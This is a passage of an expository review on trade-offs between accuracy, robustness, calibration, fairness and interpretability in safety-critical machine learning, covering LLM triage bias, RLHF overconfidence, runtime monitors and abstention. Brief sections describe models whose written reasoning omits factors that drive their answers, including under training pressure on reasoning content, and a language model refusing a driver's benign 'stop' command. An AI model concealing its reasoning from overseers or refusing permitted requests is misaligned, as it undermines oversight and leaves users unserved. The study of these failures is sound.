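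| Modern recipe with 600 passes through the data | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.06 | 0.52 / 0.31 | 0.0044 / 0.0030 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| Vision-language model | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 1.00 | 0.0044 / 0.0337 | 0.79 / 0.90 |

The first two alternatives improved most qualities at once. Adversarial training raised the share of attacked images that the models classified correctly from about 10% to 38%, but lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 8 points. It may also have reduced class balance, but this is less certain, since chance alone could produce a difference that large up to one time in ten.

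The 600-pass recipe gives little protection against AutoAttack, scoring 0.05 where adversarial training scores 0.68, although under a weaker attack it seems to protect almost as well as adversarial training does. The 0.68 is higher than the 0.52 in the table, presumably because the two tests allowed attacks of different sizes. Models trained with the recipe also classify only about 5% of corrupted images correctly. A developer who tested only clean accuracy, calibration and a weak attack would think the recipe an excellent choice.

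Hesse and colleagues also calculated rank correlations across all 326 models. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. More accurate models tended to have better class balance, to handle other domains better and to be more robust to attacks. Calibration correlated significantly only with robustness to other domains, class balance and shape bias. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that more accurate models are better calibrated, which contradicts this result. Either way, a developer has to measure calibration rather than infer it from other good results.

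### Why both findings can be true

Accuracy and robustness to attacks can rise together across many models even though adversarial training lowers accuracy in each model. Five invented models show how:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 0.05 |
| B | 80% | 0.12 |
| C | 84% | 0.19 |
| D | 88% | 0.26 |
| D, adversarially trained | 81% | 0.60 |

Accuracy and robustness have a rank correlation of 0.7 across the models, even though adversarial training lowered model D's accuracy by 7 points. Models A to D differ in their data and pre-training, which improve both accuracy and robustness. The last model differs from D in its adversarial training, which targets only robustness.

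The positive correlation in the real comparison is also weak evidence about strong defences, because it mostly reflects differences among models that are easy to fool. Under AutoAttack, the average robustness score falls from 0.2 to 0.04. A developer who needs strong protection still has to accept losses on other properties.

Correlations also depend on which models are included. Among convolutional networks, models that were more robust to attacks were less robust to corruptions, whereas among Transformers they were more robust to corruptions too. Across all 326 models, these trends cancelled out, leaving no significant correlation. An earlier study of fewer models had found a positive correlation, and Hesse and colleagues reproduced this result (0.65) with a similar selection. Many of the 326 models are variants of the same few designs, so they provide less evidence than 326 independent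 models would.

Hesse and colleagues rank the models by a weighted mean of their scores, with each measure expressed in standard deviations above or below the average. This is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but a strong score on one measure can hide a weak score on another. For example, the second-best model has a calibration error of 0.0130, more than five times that of the third-best. The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of attack. With AutoAttack, the top five are all adversarially trained models with accuracies between 73% and 77%, compared with 85% to 88% for the original top five.

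Hesse and colleagues didn't measure two of the four properties in a typical safety case, group parity and interpretability. They measured class balance, which isn't parity between groups of people, and they didn't measure explainability. Their only evidence about interpretable designs is the comparison of B-cos networks.

### Many equally accurate models

For most tasks there are many models with nearly the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model f for which

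loss(f) ≤ loss of the best model + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give 1 to 3% of accuracy as typical.

Models in the set can make the same number of mistakes but on different people. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have collapsed lungs, and two X-ray models each miss 20 of the 200 cases. The first misses 15 women and 5 men, so its sensitivity is 85% for women and 95% for men. The second misses 10 of each, so its sensitivity is 90% for both. Choosing the second model closes the gap without lowering overall sensitivity.

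Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, uses this idea to define when a trade-off exists. Requiring parity or readability restricts the developer to a subset of the possible models, so it can't lower the smallest achievable loss. But it creates a trade-off only if the subset contains none of the models in the Rashomon set.

The Rashomon set, the group of models that perform about equally well on the same data, sometimes includes readable models. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets, and when the set is large, simple models that are also accurate tend to exist. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes how Hoadley, an analyst at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, found that models with anywhere from 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on test data. His readable models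 did slightly better than black boxes. The example is old, and black boxes have since improved on tabular data.

The public-policy projects in Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, provide evidence about parity. In each project, a model had to choose a fixed number of cases for help or inspection:

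- 500 people in Kansas at risk of returning to jail, for mental health outreach
- apartment buildings in San Jose, for safety inspections
- 10,000 students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out
- 1,000 American school fundraising projects at risk of failing

The researchers set a separate threshold for each group on past data to equalize sensitivity, then tested the thresholds on later data. In the Kansas project, sensitivity had been 40 to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the thresholds made it nearly equal. In all four projects, precision (the share of selected cases that truly needed help) changed by less than 1 percentage point.

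The likely reason is that the correction only swaps cases near the cut-off. If 40 people with a 40% risk lose their places to 40 people with a 38% risk, the list of 500 will contain, on average, 0.8 fewer people who return to jail, and precision will fall by 0.16 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect precision to fall more when places are less scarce, or when the data support much worse predictions for one group than for another. The second condition would apply to an X-ray tool that reads women's films badly.

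The study is also weaker evidence than it may seem that choosing among ordinary models can produce parity. In the first experiment, on the Kansas data, no model achieved parity before the correction, so the parity came from the separate thresholds.

### The limits of searching

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) shows that developers have to look for parity deliberately, because a model picked at random from the Rashomon set is usually much less fair than the fairest one in it. The paper also proves that, with enough data, the average model in the set is less accurate than the best model by about the full tolerance. With a tolerance of 2%, a typical member is about 2 points less accurate, so a developer shouldn't set a tolerance larger than patients can safely bear. However, the paper's set includes every possible way of labelling the data, so it contains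 many models that ordinary training could never find.

Most of this research is about American discrimination law, under which a company may be liable if a less discriminatory model would have served it equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that developers can almost always find a less discriminatory model with some effort, although finding the least discriminatory one is difficult. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that critics worry the search would never end, because one more attempt might always find something better. The legal work mostly concerns demographic parity, so it has limited relevance to diagnostic tools.

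In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that finding a fairer model of equal accuracy is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They don't think this excuses a failure to search. In their experiments, randomly generating alternative models sometimes reduced disparities on new data without reducing accuracy.

They regard generalisation as a more basic problem. A rule could select everyone with a good outcome in the old data and every applicant in the new data. It would be useless, despite having perfect accuracy on the old data and perfect parity on the new data.

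A milder version of this can happen in any search. Suppose a developer trains 20 models whose true sensitivity is 5 points lower for women than for men, and tests them on 100 sick men and 100 sick women. Each measured gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so on average two or three of the models will seem at least as sensitive for women as for men. The developer should therefore test the chosen model again on new films, preferably from the hospital that will use it, since parity at one hospital often doesn't carry over to another.

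A model that is good in one respect may be weak in another. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which some small decision trees in the Rashomon set were as robust, as fair or as stable as models trained specifically for that quality. But the study assessed each quality separately, so it doesn't show that any one tree had them all. Hsu and colleagues also prove that short lists of if-then rules are easy to attack. They suggest keeping several different models in reserve and switching when someone finds an attack on the current one, though each additional model an outsider sees reveals more about the training data.

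### From metrics to values

Fazelpour argues that even a real trade-off between two metrics need not be a trade-off between the values they stand for. The first reason is that a metric may lack validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. In one case, developers wanted to find patients with severe health needs but trained their model to predict health spending. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could predict it accurately and still fail to identify many who needed care. Correcting for this would seem to reduce accuracy if accuracy were measured against spending, but it could improve both accuracy and fairness if accuracy were measured against need.

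The second reason is that a model is often only one part of a decision. In an invented example where doctors never overrule a correct answer, a black-box model is right about 90% of X-rays and doctors catch a fifth of its errors, so the final diagnosis is right 92% of the time. A more interpretable model is right about only 88%, but doctors catch half of its errors, so the final diagnosis is right 94% of the time, even though the model itself is less accurate. Combining components can also do harm, since two components that are each fair by some measure can form an unfair system.

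Fazelpour's third consideration is change over time. Doctors may learn that a tool is reliable for fluid around the lungs and stop checking those results closely. If an update improves the tool's average accuracy but makes it worse at detecting fluid, the doctors may miss more cases than before. Giving up some of the tool's accuracy to keep it consistent with the old version could then make the doctors' diagnoses more accurate. A short-term gain in fairness can also become a loss over time. If a bank approves more loans for a disadvantaged group to achieve parity, and many of the borrowers can't repay, their damaged credit records may widen the original gap.

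Fazelpour doesn't claim that conflicts between values disappear. For example, involving more people in decisions about a model can improve those decisions but also delay them. Better measurement of need also doesn't remove the impossibility result for calibration and error rates.

The argument from composition is also easy to misuse, because a developer could excuse any inaccurate model by saying that doctors will correct it. The experiment with biased models and heat maps found no clear sign that explanations helped clinicians correct the models' errors. A developer who makes this argument should have doctors read the same films with each model and compare the doctors' final diagnoses.

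## Language models in safety-critical systems

Most of the models discussed so far do one job, such as finding disease on an X-ray. A large language model reads and writes text, and its supplier trains it for many uses. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company building such a model into a product has little control over its training and little access to its internals. The supplier may also update the model without notice. The company therefore can't complete the AMLAS stages on data and training itself, and the BIG argument gives general-purpose models a separate branch.

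The four properties also need restating for a component that writes text:

| Property | Meaning for a language model |
|---|---|
| Robustness | The advice stays the same when someone rewords the question without changing the facts |
| Calibration | Of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% are right |
| Group parity | Patients get equally good advice however the text describes them |
| Interpretability | The written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer |

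*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three senses of a language model's "confidence": the probability it assigns to its words, the confidence it states when asked, and signs such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated in one sense and poorly in another. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with word probabilities, which is that different strings can express the same answer. If a model gives "pneumothorax" a probability of 40% and "collapsed lung" 35%, its confidence in the diagnosis is 75%, but neither string's probability shows this.

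### How preference training affects confidence

Suppliers first train a language model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards responses with high rewards. The usual objective is to maximise the average of

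reward − β × ln(new probability of the response / old probability),

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The best solution multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

This can cause overconfidence even if the reward is never wrong. For example, a model may be unable to distinguish between questions in a set where answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. The model starts out calibrated, giving A a probability of 70%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, A earns 0.7 on average and B 0.3. With β at 0.2, the odds of A become (0.7 / 0.3) × exp(0.4 / 0.2), or about 17 to 1. The model now gives A a probability of 95%, but A is still right only 70% of the time.

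OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that RLHF harmed the model's calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of post-training (everything after the text-prediction stage) on six newer models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, before / after | ECE, before / after |
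|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% / 69.1% | 0.07 / 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% / 79.3% | 0.06 / 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% / 73.0% | 0.04 / 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% / 83.2% | 0.04 / 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% / 58.1% | 0.06 / 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% / 74.5% | 0.10 / 0.25 |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because post-training includes other steps. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer by training one small model on the same data in different ways. Fine-tuning on the right answers kept the model well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation made its calibration worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that overconfidence also increased after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers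 can be checked without human raters.

The damage to calibration seems to be a side effect of particular training methods. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's own confidence as the reward. This method improved calibration without reducing accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that extra fine-tuning repaired some of the damage from preference training.

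A deployer who can't retrain a model can instead present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they asked for the score. Models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own instead of the user's.

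### Confidence in current models

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Deployers therefore have to measure calibration themselves or rely on outside tests.

In one such test, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished four-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a confidence with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average of

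(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident. So heavily post-trained models needn't be overconfident.

Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. This doesn't prove that all five were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. However, no calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 is clear evidence of miscalibration.

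Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading values from chart images. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two best models on the general questions, but on the charts its stated confidence averaged 98% and it got 84% right. The test had only 34 underlying questions, but a 14-point gap would matter to anyone using the model to read instruments.

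### Other effects of preference training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four small models before and after preference training on a public dataset. The results were mixed:

- **Ethics:** the models failed to recognise 57% of immoral acts before training and about 40% afterwards.
- **Stereotypes:** the share of stereotyped statements they agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%.
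- **Truthfulness:** accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions fell by 25% on average.
- **Privacy:** leaks of information that a user had asked them to keep private rose by 12%.
- **Toxicity:** there was no clear change.

Most of the rise in stereotyping and the loss of truthfulness came before the preference stage, when the models learned to imitate the preferred responses. Li and colleagues suggest that this taught them to agree with users, which would explain why they endorsed so many stereotypes. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and are now old. The newer studies above confirm the harm to calibration but don't repeat the tests of stereotyping and privacy. Hu and colleagues note another drawback, citing research in which each stage of post-training made a model's responses less varied.

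### Changing only the patient

The most direct test of parity is to change a patient's described background but not the medical facts, and see whether the advice changes. A study in *Nature Medicine* gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected over 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for others. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

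In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital's emergency records, changing only the patient's gender and first name. Five models rated each case's urgency from 1 to 5. The middle columns give the share of pairs in which the two ratings differed. The last column divides the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating by the number in which the man did.

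| Model | Full record | Name, age and gender removed | Told to be fair | Told to reason step by step | Women / men rated less urgent (full record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.3% | 57.5% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 34.3% | 46.9% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 1.11 |
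| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 48.9% | 63.9% | 0.92 |

Some of these differences are noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a model repeatedly on 16 unchanged cases, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. For a yes-or-no decision, they show that the expected rate of differences between two patient descriptions is

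average noise rate for the two descriptions + (difference in probability)².

Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 50% of runs for a man and 60% for a woman. Two runs for the same patient disagree 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time for the man and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% for the woman, an average of 49%. A run for the man and a run for the woman disagree 50% of the time, so the 10-point bias adds only 0.1², or 1 point. An evaluator should therefore count how often each patient does worse, as well as how often the answers differ.

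In the triage results, removing the name, age and gender should make the two versions of a case nearly identical, so most of the remaining differences in ratings are probably noise. If so, nearly all of Gemini's differences came from those patient details, while Nemotron's ratings were erratic for all patients. With the full record, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man less urgent in about 4%, a ratio of 2.15. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Removing the patient details hardly changed DeepSeek's overall rate of differences, but the ratio fell to 1.00.

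DeepSeek had the strongest directional bias of the five models but one of the two smallest calibration gaps. At each urgency level, the shares of women and men later admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A safety case that tested only calibration within groups would have missed that bias.

Not every test finds bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 pain cases, varying race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Differences in pain ratings were within one point on a ten-point scale, but an earlier part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. Depending on the configuration,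 the same white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

These findings are compatible because the studies cover different decisions and patient labels. A deployer needs results for its own task, model and settings.

### Changing only the wording

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on whether patients should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test. On the original text, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and physicians 90.5%. When the patient's description was more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5's by 16. MedGemma was the least accurate model on the original text, but its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points under any rewording.

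Rewording can accidentally change the medical meaning, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, but the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians were stable, so the models' losses are more informative.

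### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. *Robust or Suggestible?* describes a test in which models predicted drug side effects for users with different backgrounds. They often predicted more harm for people with little education or unstable housing. The reasoning sometimes cited the person's background, and in other cases the answer changed without any mention of it. A single unexplained change could be noise, but if it recurs over many runs, the reasoning is omitting a factor that affects the answer. A developer therefore can't show that a model ignores housing by pointing out that its reasoning never mentions it.

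Training on a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Suppose a supplier penalises any reasoning that mentions housing. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer using information about housing, or by using it without writing about it. If the information helps the model earn rewards for its answers, the second option earns the model more reward. A deployer who relies on reasoning as evidence should ask whether the supplier trained on the content of that reasoning.

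Asking models for reasoning can also make their answers worse. In the triage test, telling the five models to reason step by step lowered every model's agreement with human triage. Four of them also changed their answers much more often, either because the patient was changed or by chance. Gemini's rate of changed answers stayed at 11.6% only because it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category.

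### Which conflicts carry over

The experiments above show directly that post-training can make language models more accurate but less well calibrated, and that step-by-step prompting can produce readable reasoning but make answers less stable. Instructions to be fair also made ratings less stable in three of the five triage models.

The drawbacks of adversarial training for language models are still inferred from results on image classifiers. The rewording tests measure how stable language models are, but they did not involve training a model to be more stable and then checking its calibration or parity. The impossibility result for calibration and error rates is a theorem, so it applies to language models without new experiments.

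### A language model that steers a car

Feakins and colleagues examine Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. Speech-recognition software transcribes the driver's words, a language model chooses a script such as "stop" or "change lane left", and the car runs it. They analyse the hazard of delayed steering. They tested the system without a moving car, speaking 30 commands to it with each of four language models.

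| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Agreement with a keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5 s (model only) | 105.1 s | 63% |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 51 metres in 1.8 seconds and almost 3 kilometres in 105. Feakins and colleagues attribute Gemini's delays to its step-by-step reasoning, which might aid interpretability but here conflicts with the time limit. A faster language model would solve only part of the problem, because speech recognition alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average.

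Some of the choices were worse than the delays. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't help with the request. In another run, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, and Claude selected a lane change to the left. A test of 30 commands can reveal such failures but can't establish how often they happen, since one refusal in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. To show with 95% confidence that refusals happen less than once in 1,000 commands, a developer would need to test about 3,000 commands without a refusal.

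Their safety argument has two branches, one for each cause of delayed steering:

- **Value misalignment,** where the model doesn't do what people intend, as in the refusal to stop. The developer needs evidence from choosing the model, evaluating it and adding safeguards.
- **Latency,** or slow response. The developer needs evidence about the computing hardware, the choice of model, and continuous testing and monitoring.

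Feakins and colleagues judge both branches incomplete. ISO 21448 covers latency, but most of the models were too slow for safe steering. ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment in only a few short sections, and one of its suggestions, training with a reward model, is usually practical only for the supplier. A carmaker can write instructions for the model, but they are unproven as a safety measure until someone tests them in the vehicle. Existing standards also don't cover how to handle a model that may lack a continuous picture of the road.

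The argument also requires a safety monitor, and Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear how one would work. The keyword rule selected the stop script when GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, so running it alongside the model would have caught that failure. But the rule responds to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane, as all four models did, so it would not have flagged that response.

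## Monitors, abstention and human review

The voice-controlled car needs a safety monitor because nobody can show that its language model will choose correctly every time. Developers of many systems similarly use another part of the system to provide a property the model lacks. The table lists five common arrangements. Each relaxes a requirement on the model, but the safety case then needs evidence about the added part.

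| Arrangement | Requirement it relaxes | Evidence the safety case then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a simpler fallback | Safe output every time | Detection and false-alarm rates, and proof that the fallback is safe |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Robustness outside the operating domain | How many inputs that defeat the model it rejects, and whom it rejects |
| Abstention | Accuracy on hard cases | Error on the cases the model keeps, and referral rates, for each group |
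| Several different models | A very low miss rate in any one model | How often the models fail on the same case |
| Referral to a person | A correct final decision by the model alone | Reviewers' error on referred cases, at a realistic workload |

### A monitor with a simpler fallback

Aviation engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes a safety monitor that checks a complex function, such as a neural network, while it runs. If the monitor detects danger, a switch hands control to a recovery function that engineers have verified by conventional methods. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes a gentler version, which adjusts the main controller's commands to keep them within safety limits.

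The safety argument now depends on the monitor. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, explain that civil aviation has five levels of development rigour, from A for the most critical functions down to E. If the monitor, switch and fallback meet level A, the network may need to meet only level C. But the monitor must then detect every network failure in all operating conditions, and no network failure may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think engineers could keep the monitor separate enough from the network, but doubt that engineers can guarantee detection or bring a neural network to level C.

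Detecting errors is easier when engineers know the right answer for every input. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked on simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which looks up its advice in a table. The full system's tables are too large for current aircraft computers. The researchers trained a network to reproduce the table, checked it on every entry, and stored the entries it got wrong in a smaller table that the software consults first. The best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need more memory for a larger table of exceptions. The guarantee covers only the situations listed in the original table, not those in between.

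Nobody has such a table for pedestrians or X-rays, so monitors for them must rely on general rules. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) present FAME, a framework that turns written safety requirements into monitoring software. They tested it on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures (93.5%).

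These are good results, but the test was small. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, or one unnecessary emergency stop in 28 ordinary scenarios. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm rate for the difficult scenarios, where false alarms are more likely.

In both missed cases, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered this. The rule uses the detector's output, so it would probably also miss a pedestrian the detector never reported. A monitor that depends on the same camera and network shares many of their blind spots.

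The confidence limit can also bring back the conflict between robustness and calibration. Suppose the developer adversarially trains the detector, and its confidence in correctly detected pedestrians falls from 0.85 to 0.75. These detections would now fall below the limit, so the monitor would treat them all as failures and the car would keep stopping. The developer therefore has to retest the monitor after every change to the model.

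*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot can cause harm by stopping while it is balancing or carrying a load. The safety case has to show that a fallback such as stopping is safe in the situations that trigger it, and that the system can tolerate how often it is triggered.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, accepts in its 2024 guidance that output monitoring with a conventional backup can make up for some gaps in explainability and in the assurance of the learning process. It doesn't accept this as a remedy for gaps in the safety assessment, security (such as neglected attacks) or ethics (such as unfair treatment).

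### A detector of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether an input is the kind the model can handle. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested this with a drone that used a camera to detect people on a landing site. The operating domain allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and small camera angles. On a sample of images from all flights, the model found 51% of the mannequins that stood in for people, and 74% of its detections were correct. On images taken within the domain, those figures rose to 87% and 96%.

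The improvement comes from leaving out difficult images, so safety depends on what happens when the drone captures one. In this design, a pilot sees the camera image and can abort the landing. The pilot also has to stay alert within the domain, because the model still missed about one mannequin in eight there.

Defining an unfamiliar image is harder than measuring altitude. Torens and colleagues put transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and a measure of complexity hardly changed, but a measure of visible edges stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it. Checking for edges would catch a blurred lens but probably not a person in an unusual posture. Fenn and colleagues note that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned models, so they need their own safety argument.

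These detectors can also create gaps between groups, because people who are rare in the training data look unfamiliar, as the construction worker probably did to SMIRK's anomaly detector. The safety case should therefore report rejection rates for each group.

### Abstention below a confidence threshold

A model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, and the system passes the case to a person or another system. If the developer sets the threshold using labelled test data, the scores only need to rank likely mistakes below likely correct answers. If several groups share a threshold, a given score must also indicate the same chance of being correct in each group. An X-ray model that is overconfident about women will keep wrong answers about them that it would have referred for men, while one that is underconfident about them will refer films it could have read correctly.

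Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five datasets, including chest X-rays. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five but tended to widen the gaps between groups. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group fell.

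Abstention can lower accuracy if a model makes many confident mistakes. Suppose it gets 45 of 100 patients in some group right. It is confident about 60 and gets 25 of those right, and it is unsure about the other 40 and gets 20 right. If it abstains on those 40, its accuracy falls from 45% to 42% (25 of the remaining 60).

Jones and colleagues give a more general result based on each case's margin, which is the model's confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. If the margins in a group follow a symmetrical bell curve, abstaining more often raises accuracy in that group when the model starts above 50% and lowers it when the model starts below. When they trained models to minimise the loss in the worst-served group, accuracy started out similar across groups and abstention helped every group. This training requires group labels, though, and small gaps remained on the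 X-rays.

Later studies have found both large and small disparities. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), ordinary abstention improved overall performance on income data, but false-negative rates differed by up to 40 percentage points between white men and black women. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict students' answers abstained at almost the same rate for each gender (19% to 22%), but more often for older students (22% to 29%) than for younger ones (15% to 18%). The higher rate for older students may be justified if their answers are harder to predict.

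*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examines diagnostic thresholds in 133 models. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, so a shared threshold was effectively stricter for some groups than for others. A shared referral threshold could have the same effect. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check abstention only for broad groups, which can hide gaps within them.

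### Several different models

A clinic could run two X-ray models and flag a film if either one flags it. Neither model then needs a very low miss rate, provided they miss different patients. Identical copies don't help, because they miss the same patients. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital controls in nuclear plants shows that software faults shared by every copy are the main cause of simultaneous failure, and the established defence is to use different designs.

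Models with different designs can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data. Suppose two models each miss 5% of collapsed lungs, and a patient is flagged if either model flags them. If the misses are independent, the pair misses only 0.25%. But if the models share a weakness, perhaps because both learned to look for chest drains, the pair might miss 4% or more. The second model then prevents few misses but still adds false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients and these errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags 19%.

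The safety case should therefore report, for each group, how often both models miss the same patient. If both learned from few films of women, both may perform poorly on women. Hardware needs a similar check, since *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that redundant parts may share a power supply or calibration.

### Referral to a person

Cases that a model doesn't keep usually go to a person. This can make a system unequal even if the model looks equally good for everyone. In this invented example, the model is wrong on 2% of the cases it keeps in each group, and reviewers are wrong on 6% of the cases they receive:

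| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases referred | 5% | 25% |
| Errors by the model | 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% | 0.75 × 2% = 1.5% |
| Errors by reviewers | 0.05 × 6% = 0.3% | 0.25 × 6% = 1.5% |
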